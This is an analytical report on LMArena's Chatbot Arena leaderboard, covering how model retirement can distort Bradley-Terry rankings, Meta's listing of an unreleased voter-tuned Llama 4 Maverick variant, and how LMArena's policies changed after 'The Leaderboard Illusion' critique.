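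LMArena has to retire some models from battles because providers switch off old ones and keeping them all would spread the available votes too thinly. Under the rules at the time of the critique, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough, and that prices mean little on a site where users pay nothing.

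"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that 205 of the 243 public models averaged 10 or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025. LMArena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The paper describes all 205 as silently retired, but this total appears to include models on the official list. Its breakdown by licence implies that about 170 were retired without notice.

Eighty percent of proprietary models were inactive, as were 87.8 percent of open-weight models and 89 percent of open-source models. (The paper's appendix implies that the last two figures should be swapped, which doesn't affect the argument.) This left about one proprietary model in five still active, compared with one open model in nine. The comparison doesn't account for age or quality. If the open models were older or weaker on average, a neutral rule would have retired a larger share of them.

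Some of the 205 models may not have been retired deliberately. LMArena gives new models extra battles, including private variants, and the count covers weeks when Meta was testing many such variants. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this could crowd out older public models. Either way, the affected provider's model stops collecting votes and data.

Retirement can also distort the scores of the models that remain. The operators ran into this problem in 2023, when the retired March version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and its June replacement 1152. Chiang and colleagues suspected that users might really prefer the old version, that the mix of prompts and voters had changed since it was retired, or that it had an unfair advantage because it never faced newer models. They put the old version back on the site to collect new votes.

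#### Removing one model while the prompts change

Singh and colleagues simulated this problem with four models and two kinds of task. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles come from Task 1, and most in the next 1,000 come from Task 2. Model D is poor at Task 1, where B beats it 90 percent of the time, but much better at Task 2, where B beats it only 20 percent of the time and C only 10 percent. Model A does well against D on both tasks and beats it 80 percent of the time at Task 2.

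If all four models stay to the end, the win probabilities rank them A, B, D, C. If D leaves after the first half, the ranking becomes B, A, C, D. B and C keep their wins over D from when the prompts suited them, and they never face it on Task 2, where they would probably lose. A misses the chance to beat D on that task, and D's score stays at its low point from the first half.

Reweighting by pair does not fix this, because D gets no new votes after it is retired, and its old votes come from a different mix of prompts.

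The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a Bradley-Terry ranking. The size of the effect is weak evidence about Chatbot Arena, because the researchers chose the probabilities and a swing from 90 to 20 percent is extreme. D also accounts for a third of every other model's opponents, while a retired model on the real site is one of hundreds. The non-English share of Chatbot Arena's prompts rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, but that alone does not show how many real models swapped places. To find out, LMArena would have to bring back a sample of retired models, as it did with GPT-4, and see how far the scores moved.

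#### Disconnected comparisons

A Bradley-Terry model can compare two language models that have never been matched against each other, provided a chain of shared opponents links them. If retirement split the language models into two groups with no battles between them, adding 200 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well, so the scores would provide no basis for ranking one group against the other. The same problem arises if one group wins every battle between the two, so each group needs at least one win over the other.

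A second simulation ran 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The calculation recovered the correct order when any two models could be paired. When the researchers restricted the pairings, it still placed the top three correctly but misplaced the other four.

Singh and colleagues argue that heavy retirement could cause such a split on Chatbot Arena, but they don't demonstrate that it has. A complete break is unlikely because new models are normally matched against established ones before those retire, which links each generation to the next. The links were dense in January 2024, when every pair among 12 prominent models listed by Chiang and colleagues had been matched at least 30 times. A more realistic danger is that some models are linked only by long chains of matches. Comparing a current model with one retired a year earlier may involve several intermediate opponents,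 with some error and some change in the prompts at each step.

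## Llama 4 and the rules that followed

In early April 2025, a few weeks before "The Leaderboard Illusion" appeared, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for a model the public could not use. LMArena promised to tighten its policy and made further promises when the critique came out.

### Two versions of Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which an "experimental chat version" of the model had earned. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

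The leaderboard listed this version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta had tuned it for conversation and did not release it. The company disclosed this only in small print. Many users noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Chatbot Arena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt (standing instructions) that Meta recommended. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* called Meta's failure to release the ranked model "a major slight" to its community. Willison told The Verge that the model's second-place ranking had impressed him, but that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use that model.

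Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and described this one as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena".

Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the downloadable version and said it would update its policy.

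The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the battles. A reporter who read the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters kept preferring wordy, often wrong answers. This is one reader's impression, but anyone could check it against the published battles.

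The released version, "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct", ranked much lower, at 32nd by April 12, The Decoder reported. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* placed it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The Decoder cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, so a drop of 30 places may overstate the gap in points.

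LMArena's "style control" gives a rough idea of how much the experimental version gained from presentation. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βi − βj + γd)))

Here d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted i's answer is than j's, and γ is the weight that voters give to this difference. Arena estimates γ together with the strengths, so a model gets no credit for wins that this difference alone would predict. With this correction, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. When Arena also controlled for emojis and emotional tone in another analysis, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose. Fifth place is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the difference between the two Mavericks.

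### A score for a different model

Best-of-N selection can inflate a score through luck, but the score is still for the model that the provider releases, and new votes gradually correct it. Meta's score of 1417 was for a model it did not release, so more votes would have measured that model's popularity more precisely without giving users any information about the one they could download.

The Verge wrote that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. However, LMSYS's May 2024 policy limited the leaderboard to models with open weights, a public API or a public service, and the experimental Maverick apparently had none of these. The policy did not require a provider to show that the model it tested was the one it released. In its reply to the critique, Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, but it had listed the experimental Maverick in second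 place.

Singh and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use. The episode does show this, and it shows how differently two versions can rank when a provider tunes one for voters. That makes the critics' argument that variants really differ more plausible, though a version built to please voters is an extreme case.

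The episode does not show that Meta chose the highest scorer among its 27 private variants, because the scores of the others are not public. It also provides no evidence about sampling rates, retired models, or whether Meta trained on Chatbot Arena prompts.

According to a separate rumour, Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it and said the uneven quality that users reported came from services that were still adjusting their software. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes LeCun as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His remark gives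 a motive that Meta's own statement left out. It doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing a favourable model for each test is different from training on the questions.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

In its reply to the critique, LMArena announced its first remedy for selection bias. It said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. The label would not have applied to a provider with exactly ten variants. If those ten were identical and had 2,000 votes each, the top score would be about 12 points too high on average.

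The rule that LMArena eventually adopted has no such threshold. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for September 18, 2025, introduces a "preliminary" tag for any model that was tested anonymously and later became public. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, keeps this rule.

The newer rule covers more models but is vaguer about when the tag comes off, because it replaces the 2,000 votes first promised with "enough". The number matters because LMArena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, though it says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. Another 1,000 votes would reduce that bias to about 11 points, and another 2,000 to about 7.

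These figures are based on the assumption that votes from private testing still count, and LMArena doesn't say in its policy that it discards them. Counting only votes cast after release would remove this bias completely, but a reliable score would take longer. LMArena has restarted a count before. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, although it gives no reason in the changelog.

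The tag also looks the same whether a provider tested one variant or 27, so readers can see that a score may change but not how many variants the provider chose from.

### Matching the tested model to the release

The April 2026 policy addresses the Llama 4 problem most directly in its rules for early releases. A provider can get a model onto the leaderboard before its general release by offering it in the site's direct chat, where users choose which model to talk to. The provider must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication and keep it accessible to LMArena for at least 30 days. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it under the policy.

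This is stronger than anything in the 2024 rules, but the written confirmation applies only to early releases. Meta released Maverick's weights on launch day, so it would not have needed the early-release route to list the standard version. The general requirement that ranked models be publicly available would still exclude the experimental version, as the 2024 policy should have. The new policy doesn't explain how LMArena would discover a mismatch.

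Two copies of the same model can also behave differently if they have different system prompts, which can change the length and tone of answers. The April policy let a provider choose the system prompt for testing a public model. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that permission. It is probably newer, because it covers "agent mode" and LMArena launched its leaderboard for AI agents in June 2026. The undated version also restricts the leaderboard to "first-party" models that are available worldwide.

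The changelog makes it hard to check how LMArena applies these conditions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, LMArena announced five Amazon models with "experimental-chat" in their names. They may all have been publicly available, but the entries don't show how people could use them.

### What became of the five recommendations

Singh and colleagues called for five "urgent and necessary" changes. The table compares them with the April 2026 policy. The undated version of the policy gives the same result on all five.

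| Recommendation | Rule in 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | LMArena shares an unreleased model's results only with its provider | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per provider | Providers may test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | LMArena reserves the right to retire models and sets no shares by licence | No |
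| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments | Partly, at most |
| List every retired model | LMArena records all models retired from battles in a public list | Yes |

The first two recommendations would do most to limit best-of-N selection. Through October 26, 2026, the changelog records no cap on variants and no decision to publish private scores.

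LMArena limits private testing overall. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20 percent of battles must be between public models only. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80 percent of battles and fill up to 40 percent of all places in battles. Without a limit per provider, one provider could take most of that allowance.

A cap would also restrict the data a provider can collect through private testing. LMArena's mid-2025 policy still limited the votes it shared from such tests to 20 percent, but the 2026 text gives no maximum.

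Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the lowest-scoring 30 percent of models in each licence group. This would equalise the share removed from each group, but it could keep a weak model from one group while removing a stronger one from another. LMArena's rule applies regardless of licence. It still lists newer versions and cheaper, better rivals as reasons to retire a model, but now only as examples. This removes the "and/or" that the critics found unclear and gives LMArena more discretion.

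The critics proposed returning to the sampling rule in the paper that Gonzalez co-authored, which favours pairs whose results are most uncertain. Equal sampling would be fairer than the large differences the critics reported, but it would not direct votes to where they would most improve the ranking. The April policy allows exceptions for "leaderboard integrity and user experience", including extra battles for new and leading models. The undated version no longer mentions those two groups but still allows adjustments for user experience, so the practice may not have changed.

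In July 2025, LMArena also changed how it adjusts collected votes for unequal exposure, introducing what it called an improved method of giving less weight to frequently occurring battles. The change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties.

LMArena had been turning 10 percent of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from those battles. The prompts in these sessions tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and models already retired never face them. A shift of this kind reordered the ranking in the critics' four-model simulation. LMArena also found that the votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so it added terms to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for both.

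LMArena's clearest concession to its critics is the public list of retired models it began on June 15, 2025. Its policy does not promise to notify providers when their models are retired, although the critics had also complained about the lack of notice.

LMArena has weakened a different transparency commitment. In mid-2025 it said that from July 1 it would publish every vote used in the leaderboard, with the models' identities, so that others could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, it promises to release only "a fraction" of the site's data, though it says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data.

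### LMArena's defence since the critique

Anastasios Angelopoulos, LMArena's chief executive, defended private testing in an interview reissued in January 2026 as Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026). He called the paper unscientific and said its authors had corrected only some of its errors. He also repeated LMArena's objection to the figure for open models.

Angelopoulos said that users love trying secret models before their release. His main example was Nano Banana, a Google image model that appeared on the site under that code name and became a worldwide sensation. Arena similarly says on its website that AI companies normally compare many variations privately and that the site opens this process to everyone. Users can try the models and vote on them, but they can't see the scores or learn how many variants a company tested.

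When the interviewer pointed out that some preview models never reach the leaderboard, Angelopoulos asked who would care about ranking unreleased models. He said what matters is that every released model has a statistically sound score based on votes from millions of people. His response doesn't address Willison's argument for disclosing how many variants a provider tried. A newly listed model may also have only about a thousand votes, however many people use the site.

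He also said that providers cannot pay to join the leaderboard or to have a model removed, and that LMArena lists released models whether or not they score well. The written policy supports the last claim, since it says LMArena will finish testing any public model it starts testing and publish the score. But the critics' complaint was about unreleased variants, which a provider can withdraw without paying.

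Asked about the paper in an interview, Angelopoulos acknowledged its claim that Meta had tested many models, but said LMArena could not disclose all the details. No public reply from Singh or her co-authors to the interview has turned up.
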